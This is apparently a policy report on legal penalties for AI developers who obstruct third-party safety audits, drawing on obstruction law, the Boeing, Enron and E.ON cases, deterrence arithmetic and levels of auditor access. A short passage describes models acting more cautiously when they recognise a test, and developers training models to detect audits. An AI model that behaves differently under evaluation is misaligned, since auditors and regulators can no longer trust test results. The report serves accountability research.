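Larkfield could try to keep its auditors from discovering the skipped biology test by refusing to show them the test records, handing the records over too late to read, forging them or deleting them. Whether this breaks the law depends on what Larkfield did, what its staff knew or intended, who the auditors were, and whether the law applies to companies, individuals or both. The auditors' identity is the most difficult issue because legislators wrote many obstruction laws to protect government officials, and Larkfield's auditors work for a private firm that Larkfield pays.

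### Six kinds of conduct

- *Refusal:* Larkfield won't let the auditors see its access logs or interview an engineer.
- *Delay:* It supplies the logs on the last afternoon of the audit.
- *Falsification:* It invents a test result, or describes a test that never happened.
- *Destruction:* It deletes the logs.
- *Pressure:* It offers the lead auditor a job, or threatens to cancel the firm's other work, if a finding stays in the report.
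- *Retaliation:* It sacks an engineer who told the auditors the truth.

An honest company never needs to forge a test result, so falsification is easy to ban. Refusal and delay are harder to define as obstruction because a company may have a good reason for either, for example if the auditors ask for customers' private messages.

Under British company law, a company's auditor has a right of access to its books "at all times" and can demand explanations, according to LexisNexis' *Auditor's general right to information* (2006). Section 501 of the Companies Act 2006, reproduced in *Auditor's rights to information*, makes it an offence not to answer such a demand "without delay", unless it was not reasonably practicable to provide the information. An older Irish rule, in Irish Statute Book's *Penalty for false statements to auditors*, gave company officers two days. An AI company could easily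 export an access log in that time, but it would need far longer to repeat a biology test. An AI law could instead let the auditor set a deadline for each request and let the regulator hear objections.

The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) gives the fullest official account of pressure on auditors, and explains the rule the agency adopted under section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Its examples include bribes, offers of future jobs or consulting work, misleading legal analysis, and attempts to remove an audit partner who objects to the company's accounting. Giving auditors information late, putting them under undue time pressure, or keeping executives unavailable for questions can also count. The SEC accepts that a company may have good reasons to replace an auditor. Doing so breaks the rule only if the company uses the threat of replacement to make the auditor accept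 misleading accounts.

The SEC's rule can apply even before an audit begins, for example if a company offers a firm the job on condition that it approves improper accounts. But a company that hires the most lenient firm without stating any condition would be hard to catch. A ban on pressuring auditors therefore can't replace taking the choice of auditor away from the developer.

Whistleblower laws often fail to cover retaliation against employees who talk to auditors. The whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor, but it doesn't list outside auditors as recipients, and neither do the Illinois whistleblower rules. An obstruction law should protect anyone who gives auditors truthful information, because firing one engineer for doing so would discourage others from speaking.

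### What did they know or intend?

Suppose a manager at Larkfield sends the auditors the results of an old test and says they belong to the new model. She might have lied, suspected a mistake and sent the file anyway, or failed to check the date.

A prosecutor could charge someone who lies to a British company's financial auditor or recklessly makes a false statement to one. Recklessness roughly means knowing that the statement might be false and unreasonably taking that risk. America's general offence of lying to the federal government, section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires proof that the person acted "knowingly and willfully". Carelessness can be enough under the SEC's rule on financial audits, which applies if a person "knew or should have known" that the conduct could make the accounts materially misleading.

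Several people who commented on the draft rule objected to this low bar. Congress had banned improper influence "for the purpose of" making accounts misleading, which they argued required an intent to deceive. The SEC replied with the example of an executive who stops auditors from running a required test because he is embezzling money. His purpose may be to hide the theft, not to mislead investors, but he should know that the accounts could be wrong as a result. The example makes a good case for the rule, though the commenters' reading of the statute was more natural. Legislators writing an AI law could avoid this dispute by putting "should have known" in the statute.

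Some commenters also feared that lawyers and suppliers would stop talking to auditors if they could be punished for a careless answer. The SEC said that it had brought cases over negligent answers for years, and that it did not intend to punish honest and reasonable mistakes or people who actively debate accounting questions. An AI law needs the same protection for argument. Larkfield, for example, must be free to insist that its eleven-day trial didn't break the protocols. Carelessness also seems too low a bar for prison, so a sensible law would punish it only with civil penalties.

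Intent is especially hard to prove when the evidence is gone. Section 177 of Britain's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* makes it an offence to destroy a document that a person knows or suspects is relevant to a current or likely investigation. The defendant avoids conviction by showing that he did not intend to hide the facts from the investigator.

The financial regulator, the FCA, first prosecuted someone for this offence in 2019. It alleged that Konstantin Vishnyak had deleted WhatsApp while he was under investigation for insider dealing, according to Charles Russell Speechlys. The jury found him not guilty. The FCA had also dropped the insider-dealing investigation, according to BCLP's *FCA fail to secure conviction in first criminal prosecution*. But the Serious Fraud Office won a conviction under an identical offence that covers its own investigations. A Mr Kingston received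 12 months in prison for destroying phones containing messages relevant to a bribery investigation, according to WilmerHale's *Aim for the crime, shoot for the cover-up*. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can say exactly why the outcomes differed.

### A private auditor or a public official?

American federal law protects officials well but private auditors only in some cases. Section 1001 covers lies and concealment "in any matter within the jurisdiction" of the federal government. Courts have applied it to statements made to private parties when a federal agency had power over the subject, so a lie to a private auditor might be covered if federal law required the audit. A lie in an Illinois audit probably wouldn't be, because only the state requires and enforces that audit.

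Section 1519, in the same title of the U.S. Code, has a similar limit. It punishes people who destroy or falsify records to impede a federal matter, including one they only expect. If Larkfield deleted its logs to mislead its Illinois auditors, a federal prosecutor would need to show that it also had a federal matter in mind. Section 1520, "Destruction of corporate audit records", requires accountants to keep their own working papers but places no duty on the company they audit.

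The federal offence closest to obstructing a third-party technology audit is section 1516, "Obstruction of Federal audit". Congress created it in the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1988, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Obstruction of Federal Audit*. It covers anyone who tries to influence, obstruct or impede a "Federal auditor" with intent to deceive or defraud the United States. Under the U.S. Code, this auditor can be a private contractor, but only one working for or on behalf of the United States. The audit must also concern someone who receives more than $100,000 a year through federal contracts or grants, or certain federally backed loans.

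Larkfield's auditors would not qualify because Larkfield hired them. If a federal agency hired the same people for the same audit, and Larkfield had a large enough federal contract, section 1516 could protect them. Having a federal regulator hire auditors could give them more legal protection as well as more independence, but section 1516 would not protect auditors hired by a state regulator.

Prosecutors rarely use section 1516. TRAC, a research organisation that tracks federal cases, lists two convictions so far in the 2026 fiscal year in *Obstruction of Federal audit*. Its *Statements or entries generally* lists 190 convictions under section 1001 by March. Section 1001 covers far more people and situations, so the gap is poor evidence of how often companies obstruct audits.

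Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects a private auditor that the company has chosen and paid, but only if the auditor is an accountant examining the financial statements the company files with the SEC. According to OpenJurist's *15 USC 7242*, only the SEC can enforce the section in civil proceedings, so an auditor can't sue a company for breaking it.

Britain's Companies Act also covers private auditors of ordinary companies. Under a provision reproduced by Better Regulation, an auditor who did not get the necessary information must say so in the report, and commits an offence by knowingly or recklessly leaving that statement out. Illinois has no such rule and would benefit from one.

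The British offences have had little practical effect, however. *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, an opinion piece published by the accountants' institute ICAEW that does not represent its views, complains of "an absence of successful cases". The author blames weak penalties and a rule that generally stops prosecutors from using a person's answers to an auditor as evidence against that person. Prosecutors can still use a false answer to prove the offence of misleading the auditor, but not to prove a separate fraud, so he goes too far in calling the rule a "get out of jail free" card.

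A firm's accountants, lawyers and other service providers must give reasonable help to a skilled person whom a British financial regulator has appointed or approved, and the regulator can seek an injunction if a provider doesn't. If someone refuses a demand from the regulator itself without a reasonable excuse, section 177 lets a court treat the refusal as contempt.

Canada came closest to solving the problem for AI. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order a company to hire an independent auditor if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The Act would also have made it an offence to obstruct the auditor or give them false or misleading information. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so no court decided what "obstruct" meant.

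The table compares these provisions with the Illinois act.

| Law | Conduct | Knowledge or intent | Whose work it protects | Who can be liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Lying, concealing facts or using false documents | Knowing and willful | The federal government's; possibly a private auditor's if the audit is a federal matter | Anyone |
| 18 U.S.C. 1516 | Trying to influence, obstruct or impede an audit | Intent to deceive or defraud the United States | Auditors working for the United States | Anyone |
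| 18 U.S.C. 1519 | Destroying, altering, hiding or falsifying records | Knowing, with intent to impede or influence a federal matter | Federal agencies' | Anyone |
| 18 U.S.C. 1520 | Failing to keep audit papers | Knowing and willful | Anyone who later needs to check the audit | The accountant |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 303 and SEC Rule 13b2-2 | Coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing an auditor | Knew or should have known that the accounts could become misleading | Private accountants auditing accounts filed with the SEC | Officers, directors and people acting under their direction |
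| UK Companies Act, sections 499 to 501 | Misleading an auditor or failing to answer | Knowing or reckless for false statements; no intent needed for failing to answer | Private auditors of company accounts | Anyone who makes the statement or owes the answer |
| UK Financial Services and Markets Act, section 177 | Refusal, false information or destruction of documents | No reasonable excuse for refusal; knowing or reckless for false information; suspicion of an investigation for destruction | Mainly regulators and their investigators | Firms, their officers and other individuals |
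| Canada's lapsed AI bill | Obstructing or giving false or misleading information | None stated, but a defence of due diligence | The minister, people acting for the minister and independent auditors | Those carrying out regulated AI activities |
| Illinois SB 315 | False or misleading statements about risk or compliance; no general ban on obstruction | None stated, but an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith | No auditor by name | Large frontier developers |

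The Illinois act penalises only the company, so a manager who lied to an auditor would face no personal penalty under the act. The Canadian bill was also aimed mainly at companies. A company could have been found guilty based on an employee's conduct, unless it showed that the offence was committed without its knowledge or consent.

The SEC's rule can cover people outside the company, because someone can act "under the direction" of an executive without working there. A customer who confirms a fake sale at an executive's request could be liable, as could a lawyer who pressures the auditor. Ireland's *Companies Act 2014* extends its offence of misleading auditors to ordinary employees and to "shadow directors", people whose instructions the board usually follows. An AI law would need similar reach, because a cloud provider may hold the logs an auditor wants and a contractor may have run the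 safety tests.

### Boeing and the FAA

The 737 MAX case shows how a company can mislead a safety regulator without refusing any of its requests. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States in a case concerning MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down. In 2016, two Boeing technical pilots learned that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that assessed pilot training. They did not correct the information, and the group left MCAS out of its training report. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

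Boeing admitted the facts and signed an agreement that would let it avoid prosecution. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change. In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken its agreement by not introducing an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal that December. The department then made a new agreement that required no guilty plea and let Boeing hire a compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. The same judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, writing that he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest but lacked the authority to refuse it.

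The FAA group couldn't ask about a change it didn't know had happened. Larkfield's auditors would have the same problem if the company gave them accurate results in March and discovered in April that the model was more dangerous than those results suggested. An obstruction law should therefore require a company to correct what it has told its auditors when it learns the information is wrong or out of date.

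The FAA authorises some employees of Boeing and other large manufacturers to inspect aircraft and approve certain work on its behalf. They aren't third-party auditors, but they face similar pressure because the company pays them. In December 2020 Congress made it illegal for supervisors at makers of large passenger aircraft to interfere with these employees. Interference includes giving them other duties that conflict with this work, and harassing or threatening them in a way that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence it. For harassment and threats, investigators therefore don't have to prove what the supervisor intended.

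In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these authorised staff to approve a 737 MAX that the staff member had decided did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The proposed fine also covered hundreds of quality-control faults, so we can't tell from it how much the FAA would have proposed for the pressure alone.

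### Five disputes over AI models

Suppose Larkfield refuses to give its auditors a copy of the weights because someone might steal them. This is usually a dispute about access, because auditors can run many tests on a model without holding the file. It becomes obstruction if Larkfield rejects every secure alternative, or if it still refuses after the regulator overrules its objection. The best evidence of whether its concern is sincere would be how it treats other outsiders. If Larkfield lets contractors work with the weights on its premises, it would struggle to explain why auditors can't do so under the same conditions. A written security policy that predates the request would support Larkfield's case.

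A company commits falsification if it gives auditors a safer model and tells them it is the one customers use, provided somebody knew or should have known the difference. A milder version of this has already happened outside formal audits. In April 2025, Meta submitted to LMArena, a public leaderboard, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one people could download. Meta had called it experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer.

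Auditors could compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each model's file. If the hashes differ, so do the files, but the reason may be innocent, such as the use of a compressed version that needs less computing power. Even if the hashes match, Larkfield might have put stricter filters around the test copy. The auditors should therefore also compare the filters and settings, and send some of the same questions through the public service without revealing who is asking.

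Deleting logs under a routine policy is harder to judge, as the Enron case showed. In October 2001, as the SEC began to ask about Enron, managers at Arthur Andersen reminded staff to follow the firm's document policy, and staff shredded large quantities of Enron papers. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction in 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had not properly told the jury that it could convict only if the firm knew it was doing wrong. The court noted that companies commonly have document policies and that following one is not ordinarily wrongful.

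If Larkfield has for years deleted its access logs after 90 days, losing the January logs before a June audit is probably not obstruction. It would be obstruction if somebody learned that the auditors wanted those logs and let the deletion continue so that they couldn't read them. Investigators would want to know when Larkfield adopted the policy, whether it applied the policy consistently, and who could have paused it. A 90-day policy adopted shortly after the audit law passed would look suspicious. Since the audits happen every year, legislators could avoid most of this investigation by requiring developers to keep relevant logs until the audit is over.

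Restricting auditors' computing power or time can hide a danger even if nobody lies. Suppose the auditors want to run a cyberattack test 400 times, and each run takes five hours. With ten runs at once, they need just over eight days. If Larkfield allows only two at once and closes the test after 14 days, they can finish only 134 runs. If the model succeeds at a dangerous attack in 1 percent of runs, the chance that the auditors never see it succeed rises from about 2 percent to 26 percent.

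This is still a dispute about access if computing power was scarce or the auditors' plan was excessive. The auditors should write down what they need before the work starts, so nobody can later accuse them of inventing a shortage. A regulator could compare their request with what Larkfield's own staff use for the same test, and with the capacity free at the time. The restriction looks like obstruction if Larkfield's engineers normally do 1,000 runs, or if a manager wrote that a shorter test would be less likely to find anything.

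A model might also behave more cautiously when it appears to recognise a test. A developer that neither intended this nor knew about it hasn't obstructed the audit, and nobody can prosecute the model. The audit result may still be wrong, so the auditors should repeat the test in a form that looks more like ordinary use.

A developer that trained a model to recognise audits would be in a different position. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Investigators would need the training data, the instructions for rewarding the model, and staff messages about both. They should also look for internal experiments in which the model behaved differently when it seemed to detect a test. If Larkfield's staff had found such a difference in January but let the auditors rely on the misleading results in June, Larkfield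 would have misled them, even if the behaviour began by accident.

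## How should obstruction be punished?

A penalty for obstruction deters a company only if hiding a violation would cost it more, on average, than letting the auditors find it. The comparison involves five quantities:

- *a* is the chance that the violation comes to light if the company cooperates.
- *b* is the chance that it comes to light if the company obstructs the audit.
- *S* is what the company then loses, including fines, lawsuits, customers and delayed releases.
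- *d* is the chance that someone proves the obstruction.
- *F* is the penalty for obstruction.

A company that cooperates expects to lose *aS*, while one that obstructs expects to lose *bS* + *dF*. A company therefore expects to lose less by hiding the violation when (*a* − *b*)*S* is greater than *dF*.

Suppose Larkfield wants to hide the biology test it skipped, and that *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.2, *S* is $200 million and *d* is 0.3. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI developers. Cooperating costs Larkfield $160 million on average. Obstructing costs an average of $40 million plus 30 percent of the penalty for obstruction, so that penalty must exceed $400 million to make cooperation cheaper.

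The Illinois cap of $1 million for a first violation would add only $300,000 to the expected cost of obstructing. The EU's maximum fine for refusing access to a model is 3 percent of turnover, which would be $600 million if Larkfield had sales of $20 billion. That would add $180 million to the expected cost, and obstruction would no longer pay. But the same percentage would not deter a developer with sales of $5 billion and an equally expensive secret, because its fine could not exceed $150 million.

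### Bigger fines encourage better hiding

The calculation treats *d* as fixed, but a company can spend money to lower it. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) showed that because offenders can pay to avoid being caught, the highest possible fine is not always the best one. If raising the fine from $400 million to $600 million led Larkfield to remove more of the traces, and *d* fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the expected penalty would still be $120 million.

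*Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico 2006) applies this reasoning to cover-ups. Punishing a lie discourages lying, but it also gives anyone who still lies a stronger reason to hide the lie. In the paper's example, the fine for any act of concealment rises from $400,000 to $1 million. Someone who has already concealed evidence can spend $1,000 on hiding that fact, which lowers the chance of a fine for the first cover-up by two percentage points but adds one point to the chance of a fine for the second. The second cover-up saves $4,000 in expected fines before the increase and $10,000 after it.

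In theory, the state could punish each further layer of concealment more severely than the last, but investigators can seldom tell the layers apart. When Sanchirico wrote, American sentencing guidelines punished the second layer less. A typical first offender faced about 18 months in prison for obstruction and six more months for obstructing the investigation of that obstruction.

Sanchirico accepts that a heavier penalty also deters some people from starting a cover-up, so there are fewer cover-ups to hide, and that either effect could be larger. He would keep the penalties but put more effort into making concealment less useful. For example, Larkfield could be required to send its access logs to an outside custodian as its systems create them. If such measures raised *b* from 0.2 to 0.7, obstruction would save Larkfield only $20 million before any penalty, and a fine of about $67 million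 would be enough to deter it. This looks more practical than trying to collect $400 million.

Penalties should also depend on how hard the obstruction is to detect. Raskolnikov, in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, argues that when different ways of dodging tax carry the same penalty, many taxpayers choose the one that officials are least likely to find. A single maximum fine for obstruction would similarly encourage Larkfield to forge a test result instead of refusing to provide one. Auditors always know when a company has refused, so a penalty just above $120 million would deter refusal in the example. Deterring forgery, which has a 30 percent chance of being proved, would require the full $400 million.

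Tabbach points out in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance* that concealment costs offenders money, so it can partly replace more expensive punishments such as prison. This benefit matters little in an AI audit, which is supposed to find a danger before it hurts anyone.

### A broken seal in Munich

In May 2006 inspectors from the European Commission and the German competition authority searched the Munich offices of E.ON Energie, an energy company, for evidence of anti-competitive agreements. They could not finish in one day, so they locked the documents in a room and stuck a plastic seal across the door and its frame. If anyone peeled the seal off, the word "VOID" would appear. The next morning the seal had moved by about two millimetres and "VOID" was visible all over it. E.ON said that 20 other keys to the room were in circulation.

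E.ON commissioned tests of whether cleaning fluid, humidity or ageing could have damaged the seal, which was past its shelf life. It also produced sworn statements from 20 keyholders that they had not opened the door or had not been in the building. The Commission never proved that anyone had entered the room or taken a document, but it fined E.ON €38 million in 2008.

In *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fine. The broken seal was serious in itself, because it cast doubt on the evidence in the room. Once the Commission had proved the breach, E.ON needed evidence that the seal was defective, and could not simply argue that it might have been. An AI law could take the same approach by requiring developers to keep logs in a sealed digital archive and punishing anyone who broke the seal, whatever the archive contained. This would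 raise *d*, because investigators would no longer have to prove what had disappeared.

The fine was 0.14 percent of E.ON's turnover. The Commission could have fined it up to 1 percent for the broken seal, and up to 10 percent if it had proved anti-competitive conduct. The court cited the 10 percent maximum as a reason to punish seal-breaking heavily, since a company that removed evidence might escape the larger fine. But even if inspectors always noticed a broken seal and both fines were at their maximum, a company would save money on average by breaking the seal whenever that reduced the chance of the larger fine by more than ten percentage points. This is only a rough guide because real fines are usually below the maximum, but a cap for obstruction one tenth as high as the cap for the violation seems too low.

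### Daily penalties, prison and adverse inferences

A daily penalty suits a company that refuses to hand something over, because it can stop the penalty by complying. EU competition law allows daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, or about $2.7 million for a company with annual sales of $20 billion. At that rate, Larkfield would lose its $120 million advantage in 44 days.

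The Illinois General Assembly also provides for a daily penalty, but it is only $1,000 and applies only when a developer fails to file or correct a disclosure statement identifying itself, its owners and its contacts. Even a large daily penalty could not make a company produce a log it had already deleted.

Shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine, and a manager who ordered staff to delete records may have left by the time the company pays. The threat of prison falls on the people who carry out the obstruction, and it gives an engineer a good reason to refuse an illegal order. But prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, which makes punishment less likely, and managers may try to blame a junior employee.

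A court can also draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. Morgan Stanley faced a severe version of this in 2005, in a case where an investor accused it of helping the appliance maker Sunbeam commit fraud. The bank withheld emails, so a Florida judge required it to disprove the accusation. It then withheld documents about its failure to produce the emails, and the judge told the jury to treat the bank's part in the fraud as established. The jury awarded $1.45 billion, but an appeal court overturned the award in 2007 because the investor had not properly proved its losses.

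Sanchirico objects that adverse inferences cannot cost a company more than the violation itself would have. Suppose the only penalty for proven obstruction were that Larkfield lost the full $200 million. The expected cost of obstructing would be $60 million for the 30 percent chance of proof, plus $28 million for the chance that the violation came to light anyway. That total of $88 million is well below the $160 million expected cost of cooperating. An adverse inference alone would deter Larkfield only if the chance of proof exceeded 75 percent, so it could work against open refusal but would do little to deter secret deletion.

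In *Evidentiary Foul Play*, Nance argues that courts should use these inferences much less because they can prejudice a jury, and that judges should deal with tampering themselves. An AI regulator could avoid much of this problem by recording a safety claim as "not verified" instead of assuming that it is false. Larkfield could not then rely on the claim when it asked to release a model.

### Losing the right to sell a drug

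American drug law has a more powerful response to obstruction. If the owner, operator or agent of a factory delays, denies or limits an FDA inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in, the law treats the drugs from that factory as adulterated, even if the FDA has found nothing wrong with them. Selling adulterated drugs across state lines is illegal, and the FDA can stop them at the U.S. border.

Congress added this rule in 2012, as section 501(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and extended it to medical devices in 2017. The federal code, as published by govinfo, separately prohibits refusing an inspection. American prosecutors may struggle to reach the owner of a foreign factory, but customs officers can stop the factory's pills at an American port. The 2012 law also let FDA inspectors detain drugs they believed were adulterated, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

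A rule this harsh needs room for honest explanations. The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) gives examples of conduct that could make products adulterated, and of explanations the agency might accept:

| Situation | Possible obstruction | Potentially reasonable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing a date | The company asks for a later date without a good reason, or ignores the FDA's messages | The factory makes the drug once a month and wants inspectors to see it in production |
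| Entering the factory | Managers keep inspectors out of a working area until a later date, or leave them in a conference room without the people and documents they need | Inspectors must first put on protective clothing to enter a sterile area |
| Producing records | The company misses the inspector's deadline without a good reason | The records need translating, the request is very large, or staff are using the records for production |

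The guidance also covers limits on photography, copying records and taking samples. Illinois lets AI developers impose some of these limits on auditors. The law allows the FDA to inspect only at reasonable times and in a reasonable manner, and the guidance does not bind companies or the agency. If a company's explanation keeps its product from being deemed adulterated, it still may not excuse the company under other laws.

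The FDA often first responds to obstruction with a warning letter. *FDA cites drug firms for CGMP violations, failing to provide records* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency sent one in June 2026 to a Chinese drugmaker that had not provided information to regulators. The agency also accused Xiamen Kang Zhongyuan of misleading inspectors and possibly delaying them. The company's chief quality officer had admitted to providing false manufacturing records, including invented data in a logbook, according to RAPS's *FDA cites drug manufacturers, compounders over sterility issues*.

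A similar rule would deter an AI developer far more than the fines in Illinois. If Larkfield had annual sales of $20 billion, an eight-day sales ban would cost it about $438 million in revenue, though the loss of profit would be smaller. But the ban would also hurt hospitals and businesses that relied on the model. The FDA sometimes lets a barred factory keep shipping a drug that is in short supply, and an AI regulator would face pressure to make similar exceptions. If Larkfield expected an exception, the threat of a ban would deter it much less. A ban would also not affect a model that Larkfield used only internally, and it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

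It would be better to block the release of a new model or feature until auditors had the evidence they needed. Existing customers could keep using what they already had, and officials would be more willing to use the power. The regulator would need a separate power to restrict dangerous use of the model by the company's own staff.

The Illinois General Assembly has already written a law that could support such a rule. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A developer can currently obstruct its auditor and still file a valid statement, but legislators could require the statement to include the auditor's confirmation that it received the access it needed.

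### What a company may still refuse

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for six months, with no chance to first ask a neutral person whether the demand was lawful. The court said officers who reasonably suspected that someone might tamper with a register could guard it while the hotel challenged the demand.

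Some closely regulated businesses have less protection against searches. The FDA cites *United States v. Biswell*, a 1972 case about a gun dealer, in support of its inspections. The court in *Patel* said it had recognised only four such industries, including firearms and mining, and refused to add hotels. Frontier AI probably wouldn't qualify either, since few laws regulate it. It is unclear whether a request from a private auditor counts as a government search, but a law that punishes refusal makes it easier to argue that it does. Legislators should therefore let a company challenge a demand before it faces a penalty, and require the company to preserve the evidence in the meantime. If a reviewer ruled on the challenge within three working days, a company would gain little by objecting just to cause delay.

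In the United States, the right against self-incrimination protects people but not companies. An engineer at an AI company could refuse to explain why she deleted a log if her answer might help convict her. The company could not refuse to produce its copy of the log on that ground, and an employee holding company records must hand them over even if they incriminate her. An AI law should therefore punish the company for withholding records but not the engineer for using her right to stay silent. The regulator could ask the company to send someone else to explain its systems. In EU competition cases, companies must also provide documents and factual answers, but they do not have to admit to a violation.

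Legal privilege is a stronger reason to withhold a document, because employees must be able to ask a lawyer whether they have broken the law. In 2003 the Justice Department told prosecutors that, when deciding whether to charge a company, they should consider if it had delayed producing records or told staff not to give interviews. Sanchirico quotes a report that defence lawyers were alarmed by frequent requests to give up privilege. In 2008 the department told prosecutors to stop making them. An AI regulator should likewise not treat an honest claim of privilege as obstruction.

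But Larkfield should have to list every document it withholds, with the date, author, recipients and general subject. A lawyer independent of both sides could then read any disputed documents. Larkfield would still have to provide its original test results, even if somebody had emailed them to a lawyer.

Harsh penalties can also make employees defensive, and they may answer every question through a lawyer or stop writing down bad news. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* argues that authorities cannot punish some kinds of avoidance, such as never creating incriminating evidence. Punishing the other kinds may therefore fail to reduce avoidance overall or to deter the original offence any further. If Larkfield faced a huge fine for deleting test results, it might run fewer tests.

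The law can partly solve this problem by requiring developers to run certain tests and keep certain records, so that a missing record is itself a violation. It should also protect people who correct honest mistakes. American pilots who accidentally break a flight rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report the incident to a confidential NASA programme within ten days, though this protection does not cover crimes. An AI law could similarly give Larkfield's staff ten days to correct a wrong answer without penalty if they had not meant to mislead anyone.

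### From a missing document to a forged test

An AI regulator needs small responses as well as large ones, because an auditor may hesitate to report a late document if the only response is a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars. The sequence below would require new powers in Illinois.

| What has happened | What the regulator does | How the company can object |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield and its auditors disagree about one document | It imposes no penalty, but Larkfield must preserve the document and give written reasons or offer a secure alternative | An independent reviewer decides within three working days |
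| Larkfield loses but still refuses | It imposes a daily penalty, and the auditors mark the related safety claim "not verified" | A court can pause the penalty during an appeal |
| The refusal continues for 30 days | It blocks new releases that depend on the missing evidence and raises the daily penalty | Larkfield gets a hearing before the ban, or within days of an emergency ban |
| Staff carelessly delete or misreport evidence | It imposes a moderate fine and makes Larkfield pay to repeat the tests | Larkfield can show that its staff took reasonable care |
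| Someone deliberately destroys evidence or forges a result | It seeks the largest fine, refers the people responsible to prosecutors and blocks affected releases until a new audit is complete | The company can contest the fine in court, and individuals get a criminal trial |

Suppose the auditors ask for the full results of a cyberattack test. Larkfield objects that the results contain working attack code, but offers to show them on a secure computer in its office. If the auditors can do their work there, the reviewer should accept the offer and nobody should pay a penalty. If Larkfield then shows the auditors only a summary, it has disobeyed the decision, and the daily penalty should begin.

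The regulator should not have to follow the sequence in order. If auditors find that Larkfield forged the results, giving it another month to cooperate would only help it remove the remaining evidence. The regulator should instead copy the records before announcing the investigation.

The maximum fine should be the higher of a percentage of turnover and a multiple of what the company stood to gain, so that it can also deter a small company with a lot to gain from obstruction. American federal criminal law lets courts impose fines of up to twice the gain from a crime. For Larkfield that would be $240 million, which is too little to deter it when the chance of proof is only 30 percent. A cap of four times the gain would allow a fine of $480 million. Courts would have to estimate the gain. They should impose a smaller fine if Larkfield's staff had left obvious traces, because the chance of proof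 would have been higher.

The discount for admitting a violation early should also cover forgery. Otherwise, an employee who has forged a test result may see no safe way to admit it, and destroy the evidence of the forgery. The discount should shrink once the auditors start asking about that test, and disappear if Larkfield lies about it again.

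## How can auditors inspect proprietary AI systems?

A regulator can punish Larkfield for refusing access only if the law specifies what auditors may see. Illinois promises auditors "all materials reasonably necessary", but that phrase is open to dispute. It might only let auditors type questions into the model, or it might let them inspect its weights and interview the people who trained it.

### What auditors learn from each kind of access

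Casper, Kolt and colleagues distinguished the main kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), borrowing several of the names from software testing. With *black-box* access, auditors send the model questions and read its answers. One example is enough to prove that Larkfield's model will write working attack code, but auditors can't prove that it never will. If a fault appears once in a million requests, auditors who send 100,000 have less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it. They also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. A company that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

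*Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. Auditors might learn from these probabilities that a model came close to answering a dangerous request it refused.

*White-box* access lets auditors examine everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while working on an answer. Auditors can calculate which changes to a question would push the model towards a harmful reply, which is much faster than guessing. They can also train the model a little further to check whether its safety training has suppressed a dangerous ability. Anyone who stole the weights could do the same, so this test is the best way to estimate how much harm a theft could do.

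Even with the weights, the auditors couldn't tell that Larkfield had skipped its biology test. To find that out, they need what Casper and colleagues call *outside-the-box* access, which means access to documents, source code, training data and internal test results. They can also talk to staff. This evidence shows how a company behaves, but records can be wrong and people can lie, so auditors still have to test the model.

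Auditors with black-box access can question a system and see its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit needs at least this access, because the answers come from the system itself and auditors can use the method on any model. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that comparing inputs with outputs would always be a better check than reading source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. The comparison may be the better way to find out whether a chatbot insults customers, but it can't show whether staff tested the chatbot before they released it.

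In early 2024, outside evaluators of the leading commercial models mostly had black-box access, but some now get more. In June 2026 OpenAI let METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, test a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its safety guardrails and read its raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before answering. However, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

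### The four assurance levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much auditors must trust the company. The table shows what an audit at each level involves.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | Already |
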